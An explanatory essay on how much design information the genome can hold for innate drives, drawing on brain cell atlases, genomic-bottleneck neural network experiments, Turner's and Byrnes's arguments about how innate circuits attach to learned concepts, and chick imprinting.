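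The largest omission is probably the information needed to build the cell groups. Each group needs its own combination of active genes, including genes for the signals it sends and for the receptors that let it respond to signals from other groups. If the genome had to specify separately whether each of about 20,000 genes is active in each of 2,000 groups, that would take 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, four times what Worden allows for the entire brain.

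In *Genetic information and biological optimization*, Hledík (2024) points out that it is easy to list traits that selection might have to specify, such as the activity of every gene in every cell type, or the effect of every gene on every other. With 20,000 genes, there are 400 million pairs. One bit per pair would take 50 megabytes, most of the 63 megabytes that Rands and colleagues' estimate implies for all the DNA under purifying selection. Organisms don't specify all of this independently. Hledík notes that many traits are correlated and that selection seems to constrain human gene activity only weakly. He also finds that gene regulation tends to evolve toward arrangements that need less information for the same fitness.

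According to the University of Michigan, the fruit fly's cerebrum, where many of its instincts are hardwired, contains more than 8,000 kinds of neurons but fewer than 200 basic structural plans. If 2,000 human cell groups shared plans to the same degree, they would need about 50. Specifying every gene separately for each of the 50 plans would take 1 million bits, or 125 kilobytes, plus the information that distinguishes groups sharing a plan. Whether human cell groups share plans like this is unknown.

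Chemical signals can also be cheaper than wiring. Besides the signals that pass between two neurons at a point of contact, the hypothalamus releases small proteins called neuropeptides, which spread through a region and affect any cell with the right receptor. Evolution can get new neuropeptides by copying old ones. Oxytocin and vasopressin, which both influence social and sexual behavior, descend from one ancestral neuropeptide and differ in only two of their nine building blocks. Choosing which two to change, and what to change them to, takes about 14 bits. (The new signal then needs receptors, and those cost extra.)

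### How many cell groups are there?

The figure of 2,000 groups is a round number taken from Byrnes's rough range. Since 2023, atlases of the brain's cells have made it possible to check this figure. In the study presented in the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues took more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors and grouped those with similar gene activity. They found 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, with high diversity among neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain, which contain the brainstem.

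Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neurons than the cerebral cortex. Siletti said the difference probably reflects the complexity of the brainstem's circuits. The 3,313 subclusters cover the whole brain and include cells other than neurons, so 2,000 groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem is possible but may be high at this resolution.

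Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, combined data on 433,369 cells from 11 donors and found 452 cell types, 413 of them neuronal. These totals depend on where researchers stop subdividing. The same cells form 4 types at the coarsest level, then 13, 52, 156 and finally 452. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, stopped subdividing 4.4 million mouse cell nuclei once the clusters no longer differed by at least three marker genes.

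The number of cell types found also depends on sampling. Tadross and colleagues found a single type among only 373 cells from the main group of hunger neurons, while 5,244 of the corresponding mouse cells divided into five. They warn that the mouse isn't necessarily more complex. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covered only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where rare cell types can differ over short distances. Researchers may well find more types in these regions as they collect more cells.

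Chen and Macosko argue that we should expect this diversity if these regions contain the brain's reward function. The cortex, the cerebellum and other regions that learn consist largely of copies of the same few units, so they can grow without much new design information. The human cortex is twice the size of the chimpanzee's, mainly because the cells that produce neurons multiplied more. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, must handle hundreds of unrelated problems, each needing its own inputs and outputs.

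Chen and Macosko support this with experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups in rodents caused thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. This is good evidence that some drives depend on specific cell groups. The broader theory comes from Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring it, so their agreement with him isn't independent support.

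The number of cell types is also a poor estimate of the number of drives. Many of these cells regulate hormones, blood pressure or breathing without making anything rewarding or aversive. Siletti and colleagues found that their clusters largely followed developmental origins, so two types may differ because their precursors arose in different places rather than because they do different jobs.

One drive can also involve many types of neuron. Genes associated with body mass index were unusually active in 291 of the neuronal types that Tadross and colleagues found, and 426 genes accounted for the pattern. A gene's activity in a cell doesn't show that the cell affects appetite, but the result suggests that seven links describe, at most, the core of hunger.

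Wiring data from rats suggest that 10,000 links may be too few. USC Dornsife's *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain's life-support network* describes 40 years of compiled research on connections among 65 regions on each side of the hypothalamus. Nearly 8,000 of the 16,770 possible connections exist. Recording whether each one exists takes only 2 kilobytes, or about half that if the two sides mirror each other. But 10,000 links among 2,000 groups would connect only one in 400 possible pairs. If these finer groups were as densely connected as the rat's regions, there would be nearly 2 million links, and listing which exist and whether they excite or inhibit would take about 0.7 megabytes. Many of those links may follow from how neurons grow, in which case selection did not have to choose them one by one.

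### How many drives, and how detailed?

Hunger, thirst, pain and many other drives are far older than humans, so evolution had hundreds of millions of years to specify them. If drives got a tenth of the 1.25 megabytes that Worden allows for the brain, they would have 1 million bits. A thousand drives could then have 1,000 bits each, enough for about 40 links. Patel's thousand one-line reward functions would fit easily, and so would a thousand considerably more complicated ones. Ten thousand drives would have only four links each, unless they shared parts. The limit applies to the number and detail of drives together, and it gives no reason to think that evolution produced only a handful of simple ones.

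Byrnes's guesses, given in lines of pseudocode (a program outline in near-ordinary language), can also be converted to bytes. At 40 characters per line, 3,000 lines for the innate circuitry take 120 kilobytes, or perhaps 30 after compression. This is close to the 29 kilobytes for 10,000 links, although pseudocode also leaves out how to build the parts it mentions. At the low end of his range for an adult's likes and desires, a million lines would compress to about 10 megabytes, which is more than 1.25 megabytes but less than the 63 megabytes of all protected DNA. At the high end, a billion lines would compress to 10 gigabytes, more than the genome could store even if every letter counted, so genome size alone rules this out. Ruling out the low end requires an assumption about how little of the protected DNA concerns values.

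Less information was available to specify drives unique to humans. At the slowest rates, selection could have added enough for perhaps a dozen to a few dozen new drives as complex as the core of hunger, and at faster but still plausible rates, enough for several hundred. Evolution could also have altered old drives without building new cell groups. For example, Tadross and colleagues found that human hunger neurons strongly express a receptor for angiotensin II, a hormone involved in blood pressure and thirst, which the corresponding mouse neurons lack. By the estimates used here, giving an existing cell group a new receptor takes about as much information as specifying one link. They also found that 30 of the 91 neuron types in the best-sampled part of the human hypothalamus had no match in mice. But humans and mice last shared an ancestor more than ten times as long ago as humans and chimpanzees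 did, so most of those differences could be much older than our species. A similar atlas of the chimpanzee hypothalamus would show more directly which cell groups are new in humans.

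## How can a small genome build so complex a brain?

The core of a drive such as hunger may take only about 20 bytes to specify, but a full description of the brain's wiring looks far too large to fit in the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, puts the human brain at about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a synapse targets takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A list of targets for 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, even without the synapses' strengths. One set of human chromosomes can store less than a gigabyte, so the list is about 600,000 times too long.

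Even a lower estimate of the information in the brain's wiring is more than the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* assumes one bit per synapse, which still comes to 12.5 terabytes, and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everybody.

Zador concludes from these numbers that much of the brain's wiring is innate, because animals can do so much before they have had time to learn it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. That difference must come from something already present at birth, most likely the genome. So the genome can specify complicated behavior without listing synapses.

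### A short program with a long output

The length of a list of synapses is a poor measure of how much design went into it. This Python program numbers 10¹¹ neurons around a ring and connects each of them to the next 1,000:

```
for i in range(10**11):
    for j in range(1, 1001):
        print(i, (i + j) % 10**11)
```

A program of fewer than 100 characters can print a wiring list with 10¹⁴ lines, one for each synapse, which would fill about 2.4 petabytes. Everyone could have exactly this wiring, and specifying it would take up almost no room in the genome. *Lost in translation* is therefore right only about wiring that can't be compressed.

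A brain wired like this would be useless. Design information is the information needed to pick out a useful wiring from all the useless ones, and a regular pattern supplies very little of it. If the ring needed some connections that break the rule, the genome would have to list them. Naming an arbitrary pair of neurons takes about 73 bits, so a genome that contained nothing else could list 85 million exceptions, fewer than one for every million synapses. Any further detail has to follow from rules, or come from chance or experience.

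### Rules, chance and experience

Real brains rely heavily on repetition. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and that neuroscientists have long suspected that the whole cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. A wiring rule can also be based on molecules on the surface of cells, so that a growing nerve fiber connects to any cell with the right marker. Such a rule takes the same number of bits whether it applies to a hundred cells or a billion.

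Chance adds detail to the brain's wiring that no rule specifies. *What makes each of us unique?* describes a group of visual neurons in the fruit fly that varies in number from 22 to 68. A random process determines which of two brain regions each neuron grows into. How much the left and right sides differ in this wiring predicts how well a fly orients toward objects. The trait is stable over a fly's life and varies between genetically identical flies, but offspring don't inherit it. The flies in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* also had identical genes and standardized surroundings, yet they differed substantially in which odors they preferred. Nobody knows where the randomness comes from. It could come from the jostling of molecules, or from something as trivial as how full the food vial was.

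Even when a genome has room to specify every connection, much of the wiring varies by chance. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold the worm's table of connections about 2,000 times over. But *Emergence of clustered synapses during the development of a nervous system* found that genetically identical adult worms share only about 40 percent of their clusters of synapses, though clusters in crucial circuits are more consistent. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that the strong connections in fruit fly brains largely match between individuals. Some of the wiring in a region the fly uses to learn about smells looked nearly random at first, though researchers have since found some order in it.

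Random details make the shortest description of a particular brain, its Kolmogorov complexity, very long, but selection never had to specify them. They are not much use by themselves, but learning can make them useful by strengthening whichever connections turn out to help.

Learning differs from chance because the information it adds is about the world. Zador's example is the map of space that rats form in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability is innate, but the map's contents depend on their surroundings.

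Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, compares natural selection and learning as ways of gaining information. Selection gains information when the carriers of worse variants die, whereas a learner can discard a false hypothesis and survive, so learning can get past the limits on the genome. But Krakauer argues that learned behavior can't be more complex than the reward signals that shape it. A short reward function can still teach a great deal, because the sequence of rewards it produces also depends on the learner's surroundings.

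### Squeezing a network through a small genome

It is easy to see how a short rule could produce a grid, but much harder to see how one could produce a skill such as building a web. Zador calls the compression this requires the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it may be an advantage, because rules that have to be short are more likely to be general. In support, he points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been much larger. Genome length therefore isn't a fixed constraint, but a larger genome wouldn't necessarily hold more useful information, since selection would still have to put the information there and protect it from mutation.

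Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They used a large "p-network" (for phenotype) that performs a task, and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome) that generates the p-network's connections. The method works as follows:

1. Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of zeros and ones, a stand-in for the molecules on a real neuron's surface.
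2. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input, and its output is the strength of the connection between them.
3. The p-network trains on the task for a while, which changes its connection strengths.
4. The g-network then trains to reproduce the new strengths as closely as it can.
5. The g-network generates a complete new p-network, and the cycle starts again. In the image tasks it ran 500 times.

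The aim is to minimize

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the genome, E₀ is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice the researchers fixed the size of the g-network and minimized the error.

| Task | Numbers in the p-network | Compression | Before any training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
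| The same, with a smaller g-network | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting color photographs into ten categories | 1.37 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | up to about 3,500-fold | nearly the trained score | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on the image tasks. The digit network's score fell to that level when the researchers shuffled its connection strengths, so the g-network had encoded a specific wiring and not just a good mix of strong and weak connections.

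These results give a rough idea of how much genetic information an innate detector might need. The g-network that reached 79 percent on digits contains 613 numbers. They take up 2.5 kilobytes at 32 bits each, or about 300 bytes if four bits each are precise enough. The guess of 500 bytes for a circuit that detects slithering is therefore reasonable. Even at 2.5 kilobytes each, a hundred detectors would need 250 kilobytes, a fifth of what Worden allows for the whole brain.

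But the compression ratios make the method look better than it is. Artificial networks usually have many more connections than they need, and pruning, a standard technique, can remove 90 percent of them with little loss. The g-network is also given the neurons' labels, which in the digit task include the position of each input in the image, while an embryo has to give its neurons their molecular identities itself. Even 3,500-fold compression is far short of the 600,000-fold that a list of all human synapses would require. The ratio could rise with network size, because telling N neurons apart takes only log₂ N binary digits, or 37 for a human brain. It is unknown whether a useful network of that size would compress that much.

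The compressed networks had a head start but did not learn faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same score by training. The head start helped with some new tasks but not others. A network with innate knowledge of digits was slightly slower than a blank one to learn to recognize clothing. But one with innate knowledge of the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as a network that had inherited every connection, though its genome was 92 times smaller. The benefit came from the first layers, which pick up general features of images. Networks that inherited only the last two layers, which are specific to the original categories, learned more slowly than blank ones.

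The simulated cheetah provides the best evidence that a bottleneck can be an advantage. Networks without one often made the animal score points in odd ways, such as by sliding along on its chin or back. The compressed networks made it run normally from the first attempt. They also adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by half, since they had no odd movements to unlearn. However, the network was very small and the compression was mild.

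### Evolution without copying what was learned

The researchers acknowledge that step 4 is biologically unrealistic, because it writes what a network has learned back into its genome. Midler and Vazquez got the opposite result with networks that passed on nothing they had learned. Those networks learned faster but had no innate skill. In a second task, balancing a pole, their networks kept the pole up for about 5 of 1,000 time steps after 2,000 generations, no better than an untrained network. In its assessment, the journal eLife called their evidence incomplete.

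Evolution can still produce innate skill without copying learned connections. In the same study, networks that evolved without any training during their lives balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps. The results differed because Midler and Vazquez scored the trained networks only after training, so selection didn't reward being good at the task beforehand. Real animals have to survive infancy. Zador illustrates this with two imaginary species, one that performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. Other things being equal, the first will replace the second.

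Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) also tested the value of compact rules directly in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built a network out of identical modules and trained it on memory tasks, such as reporting whether the last n digits of a sequence contain an odd number of ones. Handling every n from 2 to 40 takes 39 modules. With 80 neurons in each, the links from one module to the next have 243,200 strengths. A small g-net could generate all of them, and the number of values it had to learn stayed nearly constant as modules were added. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the networks it generated were also less affected by random disturbances to their connections. The generated networks weren't innately skilled, because their output connections still had to be trained.

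*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) went further toward biology by growing networks from a compact genome through simulated development. The grown networks were 8.4 times as likely to be competent at their task as randomly wired ones. That figure is based on only 65 competent random networks. The two groups also differed in how their connection strengths were distributed, so the growth process may not explain the whole difference.

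Two further lines of work add features that the original experiments left out. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the bottleneck that stores a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value, which allows for chance. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) addresses growth. An animal has to keep functioning while its nervous system grows, so one compact set of rules has to produce a working network at every age.

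### Does development add information?

Byrnes argues that embryonic development doesn't itself supply any of the brain's design. Some people infer that it does, because protein folding, cell migration and chemical signaling are very hard to simulate. Byrnes compares development to Minecraft, a video game that generates whole landscapes from a starting number called a seed. If a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot takes 100 bits to specify, you would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find one that produces it. The complexity of the game's algorithm makes the right seed harder to recognize but no more common. Similarly, random DNA produces random proteins, which fold in complicated ways into useless shapes. Byrnes contrasts this with learning, which gains useful information from the world.

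The argument has a gap, though, because the machinery that reads DNA also evolved and could contain design of its own. Similarly, a very short Minecraft seed could produce a castle if the game's programmers had written code for building castles. Critics point out that lizard DNA in a human egg and womb would probably not produce a lizard. One critic compares ignoring the machinery to claiming that Wikipedia fits into a single bit, in a code where one of the two symbols stands for Wikipedia.

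There is experimental evidence that the egg influences how an animal develops. *Identification and characterization of a novel gene differentially expressed in zebrafish cross-subfamily* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the nuclei of goldfish eggs with nuclei from common carp cells. The nucleus contains nearly all of a cell's DNA, yet the resulting fish had the number of vertebrae typical of goldfish.

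However, the previous generation's genome directs which proteins go into an egg and which chemical marks its DNA carries, as Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code*. The experiment with the goldfish egg therefore combined information from a carp's genome and a goldfish's. In ordinary reproduction, the mother's genome belongs to the same species, so counting it as well adds almost no information. The same is true of the womb, which her genome also built. The laws of physics are the same for every organism and required no selection.

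That leaves whatever parents pass on or surroundings provide that doesn't trace back to a genome. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (June 2026) quotes the biologist Adrian Woolfson's view that such "extra-genetic information" is as important as the genome. Diet, microbes and culture certainly affect how people turn out, but a factor outside the genome would specify part of a drive only if different versions of it reliably led to different drives. A brain needs oxygen to develop, for example, but oxygen doesn't determine which neurons turn down body heat during a famine.

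How much to count besides the genome itself depends on the question. Aliens who wanted to build a human from a DNA sequence would also need a description of cells, chemistry and a womb. But the genome is still a good approximate limit on how much selection specified about human drives. Byrnes illustrates this with a spy who passes on a slip of paper that reads only "85". An officer who intercepts it can't tell what it means, but can tell that the spy is sending little that the recipient doesn't already know.

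### Neither a blueprint nor a program

Mitchell and Cheney think the usual metaphors for the genome are misleading. Stretches of DNA don't correspond to parts of the brain the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building, and a blueprint doesn't explain how to build anything. "Program" suggests explicit instructions that run in order and always give the same result, but genetically identical animals differ. A recipe is closer, because it relies on chemistry it doesn't describe and no two cakes come out the same, but the metaphor is too vague to turn into a mathematical model.

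Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome resembles the compressed code inside a variational autoencoder, an AI model that squeezes images, say of horses, through a narrow middle layer and learns to rebuild them. Once trained, the second half of the model, the decoder, can turn new codes into new images of horses. In the analogy, evolution compresses the information and the embryo decodes it. The fit is imperfect because much of an autoencoder's information about horses is in its decoder. If the same were true of embryos, it would support Byrnes's critics. But as Mitchell and Cheney stress, an embryo builds its decoder as it develops, largely from the genome.

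Quanta Magazine's article explains why the genome is so hard to read. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of enhancers, which are stretches of DNA where proteins gather to switch genes on. One gene may respond to many enhancers, and one enhancer may affect many genes. Some of those genes are millions of letters away from the enhancer, but the DNA folds to bring them together. The same protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another, depending on which other proteins are present.

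Complex regulation doesn't let the genome store more than two bits per base pair, but it does undermine estimates that divide the genome's information into separate shares, such as a tenth for the brain and a tenth of that for drives. If the same stretch of DNA helps to build the gut, the heart and a hunger circuit, then the circuit can use much more DNA than its share would suggest, without leaving less for the gut or heart. Evolution can still adjust one trait at a time. Mitchell and Cheney note that animal breeders can select for a single trait without shifting the averages of others, even though each of the gene variants involved affects many traits. Presumably natural selection could strengthen one drive in the same way, even if no gene serves that drive alone.

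### The environment as a library

In 2026, the contributor who imagined every child learning about bears from their parents' pictures argued more generally that evolution is like a programmer working in a very high-level language. The whole environment serves as a library, a collection of ready-made routines that a program can use by naming them. On this view, the world is even more complicated than the brain, so evolution only has to specify how to turn information already in the world into a brain.

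A genetic instruction can then be short even if it leads to a detailed concept. If a child's surroundings reliably contain a million patterns that the child could learn, singling out one takes only 20 bits, fewer than are needed to specify one innate link between cell groups. Prepared fear of snakes, which people seem to pick up quickly from frightened adults, may be an example.

The contributor also suggests that genes could act on a brain that has already learned. A genetic instruction might copy a circuit from one region to another, or combine half of one circuit with another to make a third. Since learned circuits would contain many reusable parts, a few such instructions could produce something very elaborate.

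A commenter objected that the genome is about 100,000 times too small to contain what a brain knows, so it probably specifies what to learn and how to learn it. The contributor accepted the arithmetic but replied that evolution can do more than provide a good starting point for learning.

However, the genome must still specify whatever the brain can't learn from the environment, such as which neurons should save energy during a famine. Relying on the environment is also risky, because a species whose young learn about bears from pictures will lose the concept if the pictures disappear. And the proposal to copy and combine learned circuits doesn't explain how a gene could act on the right circuit. The neurons that represent bears could be in different places in two people's brains, with nothing on their surface to mark them.

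## Can genes refer to concepts a brain has yet to learn?

Even a genome with unlimited storage would need a way to act on the right circuit. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes can't make people afraid of death by connecting the concept of death to fear, because each brain learns that concept for itself, in a place that no gene can specify in advance. If Turner is right, people must acquire their fear of death, and much of what they value, by some less direct route.

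### Turner's argument

Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training the AI, the engineer might try to write a rule that counts the trees in its world model. But at that point there is no world model to look at, and nobody can predict which parts of the network will end up representing trees, or in what form. For a human brain, the argument goes like this:

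1. People learn the concept of death, which becomes part of their world model. The world model is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections.
2. Chance and experience therefore determine which neurons represent death. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. Genes can direct wiring only by features that exist when the wiring grows, such as a cell's position, type or surface molecules.
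4. So genes can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.
5. Without such a circuit, genes can't connect the thought of death directly to fear.

Genes help to build the whole brain, so they indirectly affect every concept it learns, just as the engineer's training code affects everything the AI learns.

Sense data, unlike learned concepts, enter the brain at fixed places. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable position, so genes could connect them to a crude detector for cute faces and connect that detector to reward.

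By the same reasoning, Turner rules out innate circuits that detect when people are thinking about their family, cheating on a partner, falling for a scam or dealing with someone of higher status. He extends the argument to biases such as the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. He infers that genes specify simple things, such as the brain's general layout, its learning rules and its reward system, and that values and biases develop from these. He means simple compared with a circuit that could recognize high status, just as the code for a machine-learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains.

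The weaker step is the inference that innate drives must be simple because genes can't wire them directly to learned concepts. Even if genes can't refer to any learned concept, they could still specify a thousand complex reactions to sights, smells and states of the body, and the genome probably has room for that many.

If the inference fails, Turner thinks either AI engineers could also solve the problem that the genome solved, or the genome solved it in a way they can't copy. In 2022 he estimated a 3 to 8 percent chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought. He raised this to 30 percent in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a new training method that can confine some of what an artificial network learns to a chosen part of it. Turner doesn't know whether genes can similarly steer learning to particular areas of the cortex, but if they can, a concept's location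 would be roughly predictable.

### Does the cortex start out untrained?

The first premise is controversial. Byrnes accepts it, and *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (January 2026) includes what he calls a caricatured list of others who do. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts it, and George Ellis and Mark Solms come close to accepting it in a 2017 book. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, oppose it because they think the brain contains many innate modules for particular kinds of thinking.

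Brain cell atlases show much the same types of cell across the cortex, which gives the premise some support. Chen and Macosko infer that what a piece of cortex represents depends mostly on its inputs and on experience. If so, no special type of cell marks the neurons that represent death. But two areas with the same types of cell could differ in their innate connections, so the atlases don't show that the cortex starts out random. Turner thinks his conclusion could hold even if the cortex is partly innate, because it would still have to learn most concepts, and genes would have the same trouble locating those.

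### Byrnes's version of the problem

Turner's essay grew partly out of a closely related puzzle that Byrnes had been working on. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, you will probably feel something at once, and Byrnes thinks this feeling depends on innate circuits. But you learned everything you know about Jun and Xiu, and that knowledge exists in your cortex only as unlabeled patterns of activity. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and elsewhere, Byrnes describes explaining how the right pattern sets off the right innate reaction as a symbol grounding problem.

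If Jun had said that *Fang* thinks you're cute, you might react completely differently, even though the same kinds of information would be involved, presumably in the same regions of the cortex. This is a good reason to doubt that gradient routing, or anything else that only makes the general area predictable, would solve the whole problem.

Learning doesn't fully explain the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it is wrong, and something innate has to produce that signal.

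Byrnes's answer builds on his division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI, describes it as having billions or trillions of adjustable values that start out random, so that its first outputs are useless to the animal and might just make it twitch. The steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards and other training signals, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. (Its circuits are largely innate, but that doesn't mean fixed. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the relative strength of drives.)

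Byrnes traces even friendship and the desire for justice to the steering subsystem. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives several reasons. If the game-playing program MuZero received a reward of zero for everything, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression.

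The MuZero argument shows that a learner needs some source of reward, but not that friendship needs a reward of its own. A child rewarded only for food and warmth might still learn to value the people who provide them. The rodent evidence is better because it ties particular social behaviors to particular innate circuits. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes adds that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing else, and that adults do too. He says he would be much more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could help him more.

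### How a predictor finds a concept

Fear of spiders illustrates the proposed solution. The solution starts with an innate detector in the brainstem that makes a person jumpy when it detects small skittering shapes. The detector is crude, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that sits still.

The second ingredient is what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, a small group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, that learns to anticipate one innate signal. It receives a broad sample of activity from the cortex and adjusts its connections whenever its prediction is wrong. A standard rule for this kind of learning is

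Δwᵢ = η(y − ŷ)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of one input from the cortex and wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor. The predictor's output ŷ is the sum of the wᵢxᵢ, and y is the innate signal, in this case the jumpiness. The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment. After a few encounters, the inputs that are active when a spider is nearby have strong connections to the predictor. The rule doesn't depend on which inputs those are, because experience sets the connection strengths. Genes only have to specify the innate signal, a rough bundle of inputs and the destination of the output, all of which can be in predictable places.

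The output can then set off the reaction without the detector. That is why people get nervous when somebody says a spider is behind them, even though they see no skittering shape.

The third ingredient is meant to prevent false associations. Suppose a person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. The rule as it stands would connect Taylor Swift to the jumpiness. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem also forces attention onto the spider, which drives the daydream out of the cortex, and that the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes see. When the person later *imagines* a spider, the predictor still responds but does not change, because η is zero.

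A critic in the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* doubted that attention is selective enough. Someone who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement is looking at the bike too, but probably won't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the person does learn that exercise bikes, the basement and the lighting are each weak evidence of danger. The effect of one incident may be too small to notice, and later encounters with harmless bikes would cancel it. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would produce a real fear. A rule of this kind would behave that way, but this means the route depends on repetition, so a rare danger might never become attached to the right concept.

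### Reading other people's feelings

Social drives are harder to explain because no detector in the brainstem could respond to "Xiu thinks you're cute". The fourth ingredient avoids this problem by reusing what people learn about their own feelings.

1. While your attention is on your own body, a predictor learns to connect your learned concept of pleasure with the innate signal for pleasure.
2. You also learn that pleasure goes with smiling, because you have noticed both in yourself.
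3. An innate detector for human faces, voices or movements now responds to an acquaintance, Zoe. For a fraction of a second, your attention turns away from your own body.
4. Zoe smiles. Since your own feelings aren't holding the concept of pleasure in place, her smile activates it.
5. The predictor responds to the concept as usual. The learning rate is zero at that moment, so the predictor doesn't unlearn the connection when no pleasure of your own follows.
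6. The steering subsystem receives two signals together, one for "person" and one for "pleasure". In combination they mean that somebody else seems pleased.

This gives innate circuits something to work with. Byrnes suggests that they also keep track of whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, which he calls f, and of how much is at stake in the encounter, a. If p is the other person's apparent pleasure, the reward is roughly

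reward ∝ a × f × p

When f is positive, a friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's distress is unpleasant, which is compassion. When f is negative, the signs flip and the result is spite. Byrnes thinks the same circuit can produce a drive to be liked. It responds most strongly when someone turns to you and makes eye contact, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. So you learn to want Zoe to be pleased with you, as well as pleased in general.

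The proposal implies that innate social reactions can respond to what others feel, but not directly to what they see or think. If you realize that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't respond to that fact, because none of its signals represent saxophones. So Zoe's opinion of you can affect an innate circuit only through a feeling you associate with that opinion.

One commenter offered a simpler idea, that people have innate detectors for facial expressions. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This counts against facial expressions as the main source of those intuitions, though innate detectors for tone of voice could account for some of them.

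Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the predictors as solid, feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism and the reading of feelings, and calls the particular circuits for compassion and admiration speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know where in the brain the signal for "person" is. To find it, he suggests starting from an innate face detector and studying each cell group it connects to. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still describes the answer as a sketch, but the sketch does show that Turner's premises are compatible with an innate drive as specific as compassion.

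### A worked case: imprinting in chicks

Newly hatched chicks follow their mother and soon learn to tell her from other hens. They have to learn this because no gene could encode what a particular hen looks like. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews decades of experiments on how they learn it, most of them with chicks that hatched in the dark and had never seen a hen.

Such chicks prefer some objects from the start. They approach a stuffed jungle fowl, attracted by its head and neck, especially the arrangement of the face. They also approach things that move like animals. The attraction is broad enough to include a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. Chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator don't develop this attraction, but a little handling brings it out.

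Learning the details is a separate process from the innate attraction, which stays intact when a nerve poison impairs imprinting. McCabe and a colleague tested whether each chick preferred a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, then trained it on the other one. On average, the share of the chicks' approach that went to the training object rose from 39.8% before training to 73.0% after two hours, where 50% means no preference. After more than three hours of exposure to a lifelike model hen, chicks can tell it from another with similar plumage.

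The imprinting memory depends on a small region of the forebrain called the IMM. Chicks that lose this region on both sides before training don't imprint. The day after chicks are trained with a box or a cylinder, more places in the IMM respond to the object they saw, but there is no such change for the other object. So the memory forms in a predictable region, even though what the neurons there come to represent isn't predictable. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM electrically at 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached lights that flashed at the same rate. Stimulating two visual areas had no such effect. This fits the idea that innate wiring makes chicks approach whatever the IMM has stored, but doesn't prove it.

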